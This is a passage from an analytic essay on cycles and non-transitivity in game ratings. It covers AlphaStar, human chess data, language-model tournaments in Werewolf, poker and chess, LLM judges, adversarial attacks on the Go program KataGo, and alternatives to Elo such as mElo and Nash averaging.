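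The same caution applies to the cycles, which began to appear as exploiters joined the league. If an exploiter beats a leading agent but loses to a third agent that the leader beats, the three form a cycle. DeepMind deliberately looked for such agents. Vadori and Savani found a cycle containing 12 of 20 AlphaStar versions. This is good evidence that StarCraft II has counter-strategies a training program can discover, but much weaker evidence about how often cycles occur among players who haven't trained against one another.

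Bertrand and colleagues compared StarCraft II with chess, but they labeled each game only by its largest disc, so their comparison doesn't establish how common cycles are in either game.

### Human chess

Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the spinning top in chess games between people. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games for each month from 2013 to 2020, about 11.5 million in total, and added a year of games from the Free Internet Chess Server. They describe their data as more than a billion games from the two sites, but they analysed only this much smaller sample.

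Most pairs of people never play each other, so a table with one row per person would be nearly empty. Sanjaya and colleagues instead sorted players into narrow bands of Elo rating and treated each band as a single strategy. One band beats another if its members score more than half the points against the other band's members, averaged over both colours. When the data contained no games for a pairing with a given colour, they used the score that the Elo formula predicts.

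The number of three-way cycles and the size of the Nash clusters both peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700, in every year and on both sites. When the training simulation from the board-game study was repeated, populations of 50 or more bands reached the top.

The choice of rating bands makes these results hard to interpret. According to the hypothesis, cycles arise because players of equal strength have different styles. But players rated 1500 belong to the same band even if their styles are completely different, so the table can't show a cycle among them. It can only show a cycle between bands, which requires at least one band to score more than 50% against a higher-rated one.

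Chance can easily create cycles between rating bands. If two bands are ten points apart, the Elo formula gives the stronger one an expected score of 51.4%. The two bands would have to play about 4,800 games, or somewhat fewer if there were many draws, before its edge over 50% equalled two standard errors. With fewer games, some neighbouring bands will come out in the wrong order, and some of those errors will create cycles. Sanjaya and colleagues don't compare their cycle counts with the number that chance alone would produce.

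Filling gaps with the Elo formula also affects the shape. The formula always favours the higher-rated band, so it never produces an upset, and every cycle between bands needs at least one. Gaps are most common at the extremes, where there are few players, so filling them removes cycles from the ends of the scale and leaves them in the middle. The limit of wins times losses has the same effect. The agreement between years and sites is only weak evidence for the shape, because the same method would probably leave the same pattern in each set of games.

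A better test would compare individual cycles across years. If the cycles come from chance, a trio of bands that forms a cycle in 2019 should be no more likely than a similar trio to cycle in that direction in 2020. If they reflect something about chess, many of them should recur.

In the 2022 journal version, Sanjaya and colleagues acknowledge that the plain Elo formula isn't quite right for filling the gaps, because Lichess uses Glicko-2, a rating system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. They suggest collecting this extra information and using Glicko-2's own formula. This would improve the predicted scores, but the actual results of the missing games would still be unknown.

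Sanjaya and colleagues also suggest that cycles hold players back. They argue that a player rated between 1300 and 1700 faces many counter-strategies and has to learn more openings to advance. Many players complain of being stuck in this range, and they cite threads from chess websites as examples. But most players are rated in this range, so most of the complaints will come from it too. Rating systems of this kind also usually start newcomers at a fixed number, which adds to the number of players rated near it. Sanjaya and colleagues didn't follow anyone's rating over time, but they propose doing so as future work in the journal version.

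*JiangJun*, a 2023 paper about a program that plays xiangqi, or Chinese chess, reported both transitive and non-transitive elements in the game, using just over 10,000 records of human play. That is less than a hundredth of one year of the Lichess sample, so cycles are even more likely to appear by chance.

### Werewolf and the number of games

The clearest measurement of how sample size affects cycles comes from Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where language models play games against one another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for chess, poker and Werewolf, using models chosen in February 2026.

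Werewolf is a game of deception for eight players. Two are secretly werewolves, who eliminate one villager each night. The six villagers try to identify the werewolves and vote them out during the day. One villager can investigate other players, and another can protect them. Eight models played 31,472 games in randomly assigned roles. A model scored a win over another whenever it was on the winning side and the other was on the losing side. In each pair, the model with more of these wins counted as beating the other.

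The full set of results contained no cycle. The models formed a strict ranking, from Gemini 3 Pro at the top to GPT-5 mini at the bottom. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues then checked how much this depended on luck by drawing random samples from the games, with the same game allowed to appear more than once:

| Games in each sample | Average number of cycles |
|---|---|
| 31,472 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 2.048 |

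Anyone who had stopped after 1,000 games would probably have reported a couple of cycles that had disappeared by the end.

In a game of Werewolf between eight different models, two werewolves face six villagers, which gives twelve comparisons between a winner and a loser. A thousand games therefore give about 430 comparisons for each of the 28 pairs of models. The standard error of a win rate would be about 2.4 percentage points if the comparisons were independent, but those from the same game aren't, so the true figure is larger. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have Elo ratings of 124, 122 and 110 in this game, which imply win rates between 50% and 52% for the higher-rated model in each pair. A sample of 1,000 games can easily show the weaker model ahead in any of these pairs.

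One reversal doesn't always create a cycle. If GPT-5.2 beats Gemini 3 Flash by luck, the two change places in the ranking. But if Claude Opus 4.5 beats Gemini 3 Flash by luck, while Gemini 3 Flash still beats GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 still beats Claude Opus 4.5, the three form a cycle. So cycles can be rare in the full-sized samples even though the order of the closest models is still uncertain.

Werewolf may still allow cycles, even though the full results contain none. When two models are on opposite sides, six other players also affect the outcome, and their roles and identities change from game to game. This reduces the effect of any advantage a model has over one particular opponent, so a strict ranking is easier to get than in a two-player game.

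Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tried to rank pairs of models as teams. Eight models form 28 such teams, and one team beats another in a game if both its members win and both of the other team's members lose. The results were inconclusive. Several teams tied, including the top three, and a method similar to Nash clustering divided the 28 teams into only six groups. The researchers suggest that missing comparisons may be partly responsible, since 368 of the 756 entries in the table were zero. But 336 of those zeros occur because two teams that share a member can never be compared under this rule. Teams that can't be compared count as even, so they can end up in the same group without any cycle between them.

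### Poker

In the poker tournament, ten models played two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. Each pair played 20,000 hands in sessions of 100. Within a session, the models could see all earlier hands, including the opponent's cards, and adjust to the opponent's habits. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair replayed every session with the same cards and swapped seats.

The main measure was the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets players must make before seeing their cards.) GPT-5.2 came first with 46.6, and GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin with −94.9. Yet GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished eighth, and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash, which finished sixth.

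The first of these results is probably not luck. Each pair played 200 matches, or 100 if a repeated session and its original count as one. In either case, 65% is at least three standard errors from an even score. The result against Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance.

GPT-5 mini lost to the seven other models, so this upset is part of a cycle only if one of the Gemini models beat one of those seven. None of them beat GPT-5.2, which beat every other model, or o3, which lost only to GPT-5.2. That leaves Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

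Grok 4 had a winning record against only three opponents. One was GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. If there is no cycle through GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 can't have lost to either Gemini model. Leaving aside exact ties, the two Gemini models must then be the other two opponents it beat, and it must have lost to everyone else, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which both lost chips overall while Grok 4 finished third. This is possible, and the models would then have a strict order by matches won, with the two Gemini models at the bottom and GPT-5 mini just above them. A cycle seems at least as likely, but the upset doesn't prove one.

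Even a cycle in matches won might not be a cycle in chips won. Suppose a model wins 65 matches by 20 big blinds each and loses 35 by 60 each. It has won nearly two thirds of its matches but is down 800 big blinds. A similar result is plausible for GPT-5 mini, which raised with 98% of its hands when it was first to act. Gemini 3 Pro folded its big blind to 44% of such raises from its opponents, so GPT-5 mini could have won many small pots and still lost some very large ones. Grok 4 shows the opposite pattern. It won a lot of chips from a few opponents but had a losing or even record against most of the others.

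The two measures give different payoff tables for the same hands. The models were instructed to win as many chips as possible on average, so the table of chips is the fairer test of what they were trying to do, but it is also noisier. The 95% margins on the models' overall results, each based on about 180,000 hands, are mostly between 4 and 12 big blinds per 100 hands. A single pairing has a ninth as many hands, so its margin would typically be about three times as wide, which is larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models.

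### Chess between language models

In chess, the ratings of eleven models ranged from 0 for DeepSeek V3.2 (the researchers set the lowest rating to zero) to 1325 for Gemini 3 Pro. Each pair played 40 games, so the standard error of a score between two evenly matched models is about eight percentage points. That is too few games to detect a cycle among models of nearly equal strength. Cycles among widely separated models are less likely. For example, o3 was 288 points behind the second-placed Gemini 3 Flash, so its expected score against that model was only 16%.

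Czarnecki and colleagues would expect openings to create cycles, and a second version of the tournament partly tests this. When the models could choose their own first moves, they always played the Sicilian Defence. The second tournament started each game from one of 20 popular positions after two moves. The ranking stayed the same, except that the two Gemini models, which were nearly equal, swapped places.

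Openings may still matter for stronger players. The weaker models often attempted illegal moves and needed more than five retries per game, in many cases more than ten. A model that made four illegal attempts in a row lost the game. At this level, the models differ mainly in whether they can keep track of the board, and a model that can't will lose to nearly any opponent that can. Large differences in such a basic ability tend to produce a clear ranking.

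### Language models as judges

Cycles can also appear in a judge's preferences. Developers often use one language model to compare the answers of other models, either to rank or train them. The judge's preferences are circular if it prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu et al., 2025) examined AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every model's answers with those of a single baseline model. The paper found that LLM judges have circular preferences and that the ranking changes with the choice of baseline. Hamilton and colleagues described the same dependence on the schedule for Elo, and comparing every model only with the baseline is one of their loop-free schedules.

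Xu and colleagues measure the percentage of trios of answers on which the judge's preferences are circular. A judge that tosses a coin for each comparison would score 25% on average, the same rate as for trios of equal players who meet once each. For a large set of answers, 25% is also close to the highest possible score, because the number of cycles is greatest when every answer wins half its comparisons. A score of 10% would therefore be worse than it sounds, at about 40% of the maximum.

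Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, used this measure on judges that assess mathematical and medical reasoning. They were trying to stop models from recalling a memorized answer and then inventing an argument for it. In their method, the model solves a problem normally and also writes solutions after being told the answer. The judge then compares the normal solution with the others. Every judge they tested produced fewer circular preferences this way than when it compared normal solutions with one another. The percentage of circular preferences also fell as the judges got larger.

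Part of the improvement probably comes from easier comparisons. Lin and colleagues found that solutions written with a known answer tend to have several flaws, so even a small judge can usually tell which is better. Circular preferences are most likely when the answers are nearly equal in quality, just as cycles in Werewolf appeared when models were nearly equal in strength.

The order in which a judge sees the answers can also create a cycle. If a judge always prefers the first answer and sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, its preferences will form a cycle whatever the answers contain. Lin and colleagues have the judge compare each pair in both orders and average the results, which cancels this bias.

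Another way to avoid circular preferences is to have the judge score each answer separately. Lin and colleagues are inconsistent about this, writing in one place that such scores can express only transitive preferences and in another that judges who give them are especially prone to circular ones. The first statement is correct for a fixed set of scores, but separate scores can still be unreliable. In tests by Lin and colleagues, two of the three small judges did little better than guessing when they assessed solutions one at a time.

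A judge with no circular preferences on any single question can still produce a cycle among the models it ranks. Suppose it ranks the answers of models A, B and C to three questions. From best to worst, its order is A, B, C on the first question; B, C, A on the second; and C, A, B on the third. A then beats B on two of the three questions, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

Nor does a low percentage of circular preferences make a judge accurate. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never contradict itself.

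## How a weak player can beat a strong one

Chance creates cycles mostly among players of nearly equal strength. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a cycle in Go that chance can't explain. A program far stronger than any human loses almost every game to an opponent that beginners can beat. These results are consistent because "strong" can mean two different things.

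### Two meanings of "strong"

A player can be strong in two senses. In the everyday sense, a player is strong if it does well on average against the opponents it normally meets, and weak if it does badly. Elo ratings approximate this. In the other sense, a player is strong if no opponent can do well against it, even one designed to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock scores 50% on average against opponents who choose moves at random, which is as good as anyone can do against them, but loses every game to one who always plays paper.

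Game theorists measure the second kind of strength by exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would win against a player than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but any opponent that beats a player sets a lower limit on it. If one opponent wins 97% of its games against the player, the best possible opponent would win at least 97%.

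One bad pairing barely changes an average over many opponents. An agent that wins 99% of its games against each of 1,000 opponents and 3% against one more still averages 98.9%. Suppose the 1,000 are equally strong and the other opponent, a specialist, wins only 1% of its games against them. Without the specialist, the agent's Elo rating is 798 points above that of the 1,000. Including the specialist in a full round robin lowers this lead to 782 points and puts the specialist 782 points below the 1,000. These ratings imply that the specialist has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of beating the agent, but it actually wins 97% of their games.

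The agent's losses to the specialist would lower its rating more if the two met more often, since Elo ratings depend on the schedule. If the agent played the specialist in half its games, its average score would fall to 51%. In an ordinary field, though, the specialist has little or no effect on the rating, because it is one opponent among many or nobody has built it yet.

### How a specialist wins

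A program learns from the positions that come up in its training games, and its developers test it in games against other programs and people. These games cover only the positions that ordinary opponents produce. In other positions, the program's judgement may be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

Self-play is especially prone to this because both sides have the same faults. If a program wrongly evaluates a certain kind of position as safe, its copy makes the same error and does not attack there, so the mistake goes unpunished and uncorrected. Wang and colleagues point out that training tends to find and repair the faults that are easy to discover. The faults that survive are more likely to be ones an opponent can exploit only with a long plan that looks like a losing one until near the end.

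A specialist has to steer the game into positions the target misjudges and play well enough there to take advantage of the mistake. It can be poor at everything else if the target's mistake is big enough to make up for what the specialist loses on the way. Against an opponent without the fault, the specialist gives away points for nothing and loses easily. The specialist therefore beats the strong program and loses to much weaker players, who in turn lose to the strong program.

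### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of visits measures the amount of search, and is roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search, is superhuman with more than 128 visits, and is over 600 Elo points ahead of the best human with 512 visits. These estimates come from a chain of rating differences that starts with another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the chain depends on transitivity. Although their paper is about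 a cycle, the assumption is reasonable here because each link is a contest between ordinary players, and Elo usually predicts those well.

The attacker trained against frozen copies of KataGo, which no longer learned. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but couldn't inspect its internal settings. The attacker started with random play against an early, weak version of KataGo. As it began to win, it faced later versions, and then KataGo with more search.

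The first attacker exploited the way a game of Go ends. Both players pass, and the rules KataGo used for computer play then count whatever is on the board. The attacker lured KataGo into passing while stray stones still kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, then passed too and won. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training that took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

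They repeated the training against the patched version and got a second attacker that wins in a completely different way. It took 14% of KataGo's computing. It wins just as reliably against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits. The last two rows are based on 50 games each, so their 95% margins of error are about 11 or 12 percentage points, but even 72% is above 50% by more than that. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

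The attacker begins with a small group of stones that soon looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up to form a ring, and the attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. In Go, a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it, so a surrounded ring without enough safe space is in danger. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chances of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker started the small group on move 20 and began surrounding the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time until move 189, but it didn't, and it lost the ring and the game. In many games, KataGo estimates its chances at above 99% until one move before the capture.

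Wu suggested that networks like KataGo's have trouble judging whether a ring-shaped group is safe because such groups rarely occur in normal games. Wang and colleagues tested this by recolouring or moving one or two stones, which broke the ring but left the real situation practically the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. This is good evidence that the network has a specific fault, which the attacker has learned to exploit.

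Beginners don't have this fault. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the attacker by 36.5 points playing black and by 65.5 playing white. Wang and colleagues also put the attacker on the public server KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ended at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves in those games, which may have lost it some games against people. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the attacker also does badly against some other versions of KataGo.

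The attacker beats KataGo, amateurs beat the attacker, and KataGo beats amateurs. On the Elo scale, the attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would normally put it 623 points above a program that no professional can match.

Attackers trained against the 2022 KataGo network did worse against a much earlier and weaker version. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier version doesn't detect the danger at all. It plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group.

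People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on KGS at the time, and won again after giving it a head start of nine stones, which is normally hopeless against a program of that strength. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the attack against several other Go programs. The original attacker, without any further training, won only 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It was still choosing moves based on how KataGo would reply, whereas a person can adjust the plan to a new opponent.

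Pelrine's wins over KataGo make a second cycle, in which no player is a beginner. A top professional who didn't know the trick would presumably beat him in a normal game, and KataGo would beat the professional.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

The most obvious fix is more search, and it helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But a later version of the attacker, trained against a KataGo that searched more, set up captures that KataGo had to look further ahead to see. The capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 for an earlier version.

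In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of retraining or rebuilding the program. They wanted a version that wouldn't make losing mistakes a human would easily avoid, and that an attacker trained with little compute couldn't reliably beat.

The first defence was Wu's own. From December 2022, he started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against the new network, even when the network was limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that network, and it started winning again, still by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues got the same result with networks that had received more than twice as much of this training.

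For the second defence, they trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so Wu had suspected it of learning a local test for safety that fails on large groups. These are the results for the best ring attacks:

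| Target | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each network faced a different attacker, so the rise from 2023 to 2024 doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. None of the attackers matched the original 97% at 4,096 visits, so the defences had some effect. But even the lowest figure in the table is far higher than any human could expect without the trick against a program this strong.

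The December 2023 network also had a fault unrelated to rings. Another attacker got it to give away two stones when it had to take one back at once, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. This attacker won 91% of its games against the network at 512 visits, a level of search that Tseng and colleagues still count as superhuman, but it did worse when the network searched more.

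The nine-round network nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against. People would have found the ninth attacker's rings no harder to handle than the earlier ones, since they differed only in details such as size, position and the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker without letting it practise on any of the intermediate networks. Trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended network, it won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks trained with so little computing much harder when KataGo searched more.

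Three programs in the nine-round experiment form a cycle. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo of 2022 beats the nine-round network 66% of the time. The nine-round network nearly always beats the original attacker, which beats the undefended KataGo in 97% of games. Learning to resist the attacker reduced the program's ordinary strength by about 115 Elo points, judging by the 66% win rate. A developer who compared the two networks only by their games against each other would have rejected the nine-round network, even though it is safer against the attacker.

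The vision transformer's losses showed that the convolutional design was not the sole cause. The transformer had reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals, but a version of the attacker with further training beat it in most games. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of the time at 512 visits. The transformer had received little training by KataGo's standards, and its attacker had used more than four times as much computing. Tseng and colleagues also mention another group's hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust but still vulnerable.

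The researchers consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, but they haven't tested this by training a strong Go program some other way. One alternative is to train against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. In the spinning top model, self-play is safe only if one opponent is enough to cover the cycles at a program's level, and here it clearly wasn't. Training against a population could teach a program to resist the ring attack only if it first produced something like that attack on its own.

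The researchers report on their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that defending against any fixed attack was "quick and easy". Finding attacks, however, took 18 times as much computing as the defence over the nine rounds. They hope that faster ways of finding attacks, or training that generalises from fewer examples, could give defenders the advantage. Tseng and colleagues published the final version of their paper in April 2025, but the newest network in it dates from May 2024, so the paper doesn't show how well later networks resist attack.

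*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster way to look for such faults. Its method, MADRID, searches directly for situations in which a program plays badly, without training an attacker. It works with many kinds of program, but finding such a situation is weaker evidence of a fault than finding an opponent that wins, because someone still has to show that an opponent can steer a real game into it.

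### Does this refute the spinning top?

According to the spinning-top hypothesis, cycles should become rarer as players approach the highest level of skill. Wang and colleagues therefore expected contests involving a program as strong as KataGo to be mostly transitive, and they present their attacker as evidence that these contests are not.

The attacker also undermines the idealised version of the hypothesis, in which every strategy beats everything in the layers below. Anyone who loses to KataGo but beats the attacker forms a cycle with them, and that includes nearly everyone from competent beginners to world champions. All of these players therefore belong in the same layer as KataGo and the attacker.

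Nash clusters hold up better, but they can rank the attacker above an amateur who beats it. This happens in a group of KataGo, a professional, an amateur and the attacker, if each pairing is counted as a win or a loss. The equilibrium plays KataGo, the professional and the attacker a third of the time each. It leaves out the amateur, who loses to two of them. The attacker is therefore in the top cluster and the amateur in the second. By mean win rate, the amateur and the attacker are level, and adding more amateurs would drop the attacker to last place. Whether the cycle lies near the top or stretches from top to bottom thus depends on whether players are ranked by Nash cluster or by mean win rate.

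Supporters of the hypothesis can answer that superhuman play may still be far from perfect play. That is certainly true of KataGo, because a perfect player would never lose a two-game match with the colours swapped. KataGo's Elo rating also rises steadily each time its search is multiplied, with no sign of a ceiling in the range that Wang and colleagues plot. All human play, and KataGo's too, could lie in the wide part of the spinning top.

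This answer saves the hypothesis but makes it hard to refute. Nobody knows where perfect play is on the scale, so one could explain away any cycle by saying that its members weren't good enough. The answer also undermines Czarnecki and colleagues' explanation for AlphaGo, that strong Go programs need few training opponents because they are already above the widest part. KataGo is probably stronger than AlphaGo was. If KataGo is still in the wide part, then self-play worked there for years, at least in that results against ordinary opponents kept improving, although it didn't remove the fault with rings.

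The spinning top hypothesis also describes the whole space of strategies, and it allows for some cycles at almost any skill level. A few attackers don't show how common cycles are among strong strategies, especially since nearly all of the successful ones use variations of one trick and all come from one training method.

But Czarnecki and colleagues' evidence for the hypothesis also comes from samples, namely search programs on small boards and AlphaStar's league. If those samples count for the hypothesis, an attacker on the full Go board has to count against it. The KataGo cycle also differs in kind from the cycles the hypothesis describes. Those are supposed to arise from differences in style among players of similar strength, but in the KataGo cycle a beginner-level player beats a superhuman one, which is hard to attribute to style.

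Another objection is that the contest was unfair. The attacker had access to KataGo's network and unlimited practice against it, while KataGo was frozen and could not adapt. A human champion who lost to the same trick a few times would stop falling for it, and KataGo also became nearly immune to the original attacker after some retraining.

This doesn't work as a defence of the spinning top hypothesis, because the hypothesis is based on payoff tables of fixed strategies. A retrained KataGo is a different strategy with its own row. Special access wasn't essential either, since Pelrine beat bots he couldn't inspect. When KataGo adapted, further training produced attackers that beat it again.

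The frozen target does affect how often such cycles turn up. Wang and colleagues searched for an opponent that beats KataGo, much as the exploiters did in AlphaStar's league. They know of nobody who had exploited the fault before, although people had been playing and analysing with KataGo since 2019. Cycles involving KataGo may therefore have been very rare among ordinary players, and its rating was a good guide to its results. A count of cycles in ordinary games would have supported the hypothesis until someone trained the attacker.

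The case shows that even the strongest Go programs of 2022 to 2024 could not be trusted to beat weak players. Cycles might still become rarer somewhere between KataGo's level and perfect play.

One could test whether stronger programs are harder to beat by giving attackers equal resources against programs of different strengths. Some of Wang and colleagues' results hint that they are. Without search, a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through its training lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random, mostly because the network passed too early. The 2022 network did much better against such simple opponents, and the trained attacker's win rate fell as KataGo searched more. That win rate may fall very slowly, though. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

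## What can replace a single rating

People use a single rating to predict matches and to rank players. Most alternatives are better than Elo at one of these and worse at the other.

### More numbers per player

The most direct remedy keeps Elo's formula and adds terms for cycles. In the 2018 paper that criticised Elo, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed multidimensional Elo, or mElo. It gives each player an ordinary rating *r* and a point (*u*, *v*) in a disc game:

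$$\text{log-odds}(i, j) = r_i - r_j + (u_i v_j - v_i u_j)$$

Each further disc adds two numbers per player. For the invented players A, B and C, the log-odds were 1.0 for A against B, 1.0 for B against C and 0.4 for C against A. Ratings of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 plus one disc for the leftover cycle reproduce all three. This model uses nine numbers (three ratings and six for the disc) to describe three results, so mElo is only worthwhile in larger groups, where a few discs may account for many pairings.

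Balduzzi and colleagues tried one disc on their eight Go programs. In the cycle of Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, mElo picks the right favourite every time, while Elo gets two of the three wrong:

| Pairing | Actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

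They fitted and checked the model on the same table, though. With three numbers for each of eight programs, mElo has up to 24 numbers to describe 28 pairings, so a close fit was likely. The test shows that mElo can represent this cycle, but it is weak evidence of how well the model predicts pairings it wasn't fitted to.

The disc in mElo corrects the predictions, but the ratings are still averages, so the rating list can have the same faults as before. In the table where player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time, player 2 still has the highest *r*.

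Bertrand and colleagues do without the separate rating and use only discs. In a transitive disc, where every *v* can be made positive, the formula becomes

$$\text{log-odds}(i, j) = v_i v_j (s_i - s_j), \qquad s_i = u_i / v_i$$

They call *s* a player's strength and *v* its consistency. The stronger player is always the favourite, and the two consistencies determine by how much. If everyone has the same consistency, this is an Elo rating. These values reproduce the 55%, 55% and 95% table exactly:

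| | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2.94 | 0.068 |
| Player 2 | 1.47 | 2 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 is the strongest but has so little consistency that all its matches are nearly even. Other values fit the table just as well. All of them give player 1 the greatest strength and player 2 the greatest consistency, but the gaps between players differ, so a strength of 2.94 can't be interpreted by itself.

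Both numbers can be updated after each game, as in Elo. Strength rises when a player does better than the formula predicted and falls when they do worse. Consistency rises when a player beats someone weaker or loses to someone stronger, and falls after an upset, whether the player won or lost.

A disc rating yields a ranking only when the largest disc is transitive. No choice of coordinates makes every *v* positive for A, B and C, so they have no strengths by which to rank them. Bertrand and colleagues got a fully transitive disc from games between strong Lichess players once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. Their StarCraft II data never looked that transitive, even when they required more than 200 games per pair.

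### Predicting hidden results

Predicting hidden entries is a fairer test. Bertrand and colleagues did this with artificial blends of an Elo game and a cyclic disc game, comparing Elo, mElo and the disc rating, with up to three discs each.

A single disc hardly helped with an equal blend of the disc game and Elo. When the table was three quarters disc game and one quarter Elo, it cut the mean squared error from Elo's 0.063 to 0.012. With the proportions reversed, the error was 0.0098 with a single disc and 0.010 with Elo, so doubling the numbers per player gained almost nothing. Both were typically off by about ten percentage points, and adding a second disc reduced this to less than three.

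They also report results for mElo, but these look doubtful. On a pure Elo game, mElo with one disc has an error of 0.0027, while plain Elo has practically none. mElo contains an Elo rating, so it should do better. Its errors also match, in every column, those of a different method that fits one disc to probabilities and has no rating. Either the figures are a mistake or the fitting went wrong, so they are poor evidence against mElo.

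On the tables from the spinning-top study, the disc rating predicted hidden results better on average than mElo did, while using fewer numbers per player. The gains over Elo were largest in Blotto and Kuhn poker. But for Connect Four and Quoridor on the 4×4 board, adding parameters didn't improve the predictions, and Bertrand and colleagues say they can't explain why. In two tables of pure noise, adding parameters made the predictions worse because the models fit random variation in the visible entries.

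Nearly all of these tables come from programs that played every pairing. Tang and colleagues found that plain Elo usually beat the disc model on records of human play, which are much sparser. Extra numbers are most useful when there are few players, many games and a lot of cycling.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' other proposal, Nash averaging, is for ranking players, not predicting matches. It uses a hypothetical game in which two people each choose a player, or a mixture of players, from the payoff table. The payoff is the log-odds of one choice against the other. Each player's score is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture of this game.

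For A, B and C, the weights follow from the condition that everyone in the mixture must break even. A gains 1.0 against B and loses 0.4 against C, so C needs two and a half times the weight of B. B loses 1.0 to A and gains 1.0 against C, so A and C need equal weights:

| | Weight in the mixture | Average log-odds against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.417 | 0.167 × 1.0 − 0.417 × 0.4 = 0 |
| B | 0.167 | 0.417 × 1.0 − 0.417 × 1.0 = 0 |
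| C | 0.417 | 0.417 × 0.4 − 0.167 × 1.0 = 0 |

All three players tie, which is reasonable for a cycle. In a cycle of three, each player's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's weight is small because C's edge over A is narrow, not because B is a worse player.

Now suppose a copy of C joins. The mixture stays in equilibrium however the two copies split C's weight, because A and B each do equally well against either copy. Nash averaging uses the most evenly spread equilibrium, which gives each copy a weight of 0.208. A, B and both copies of C still score zero. In an Elo round robin, adding the same copy moves B 35 points ahead of A.

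Near-copies are harmless too. If the new C is the same against A and B but beats the old one 51% of the time, it gets the full 0.417 weight, and the old C's score drops only to −0.017. A player that loses to everybody gets no weight, so it doesn't affect the others' scores. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that evaluators can include every agent and task they have without biasing the result.

However, a small change in results can make the scores jump. If C beats A 50.1% of the time, all three players tie at zero. If A beats C 50.1% of the time, A beats everyone and gets all the weight. C then scores about −0.004. B drops from zero to −1.0, its log-odds against A, even though none of B's results have changed. Balduzzi and colleagues prove a weaker kind of stability, in which a small change in the table makes the old mixture at most slightly beatable.

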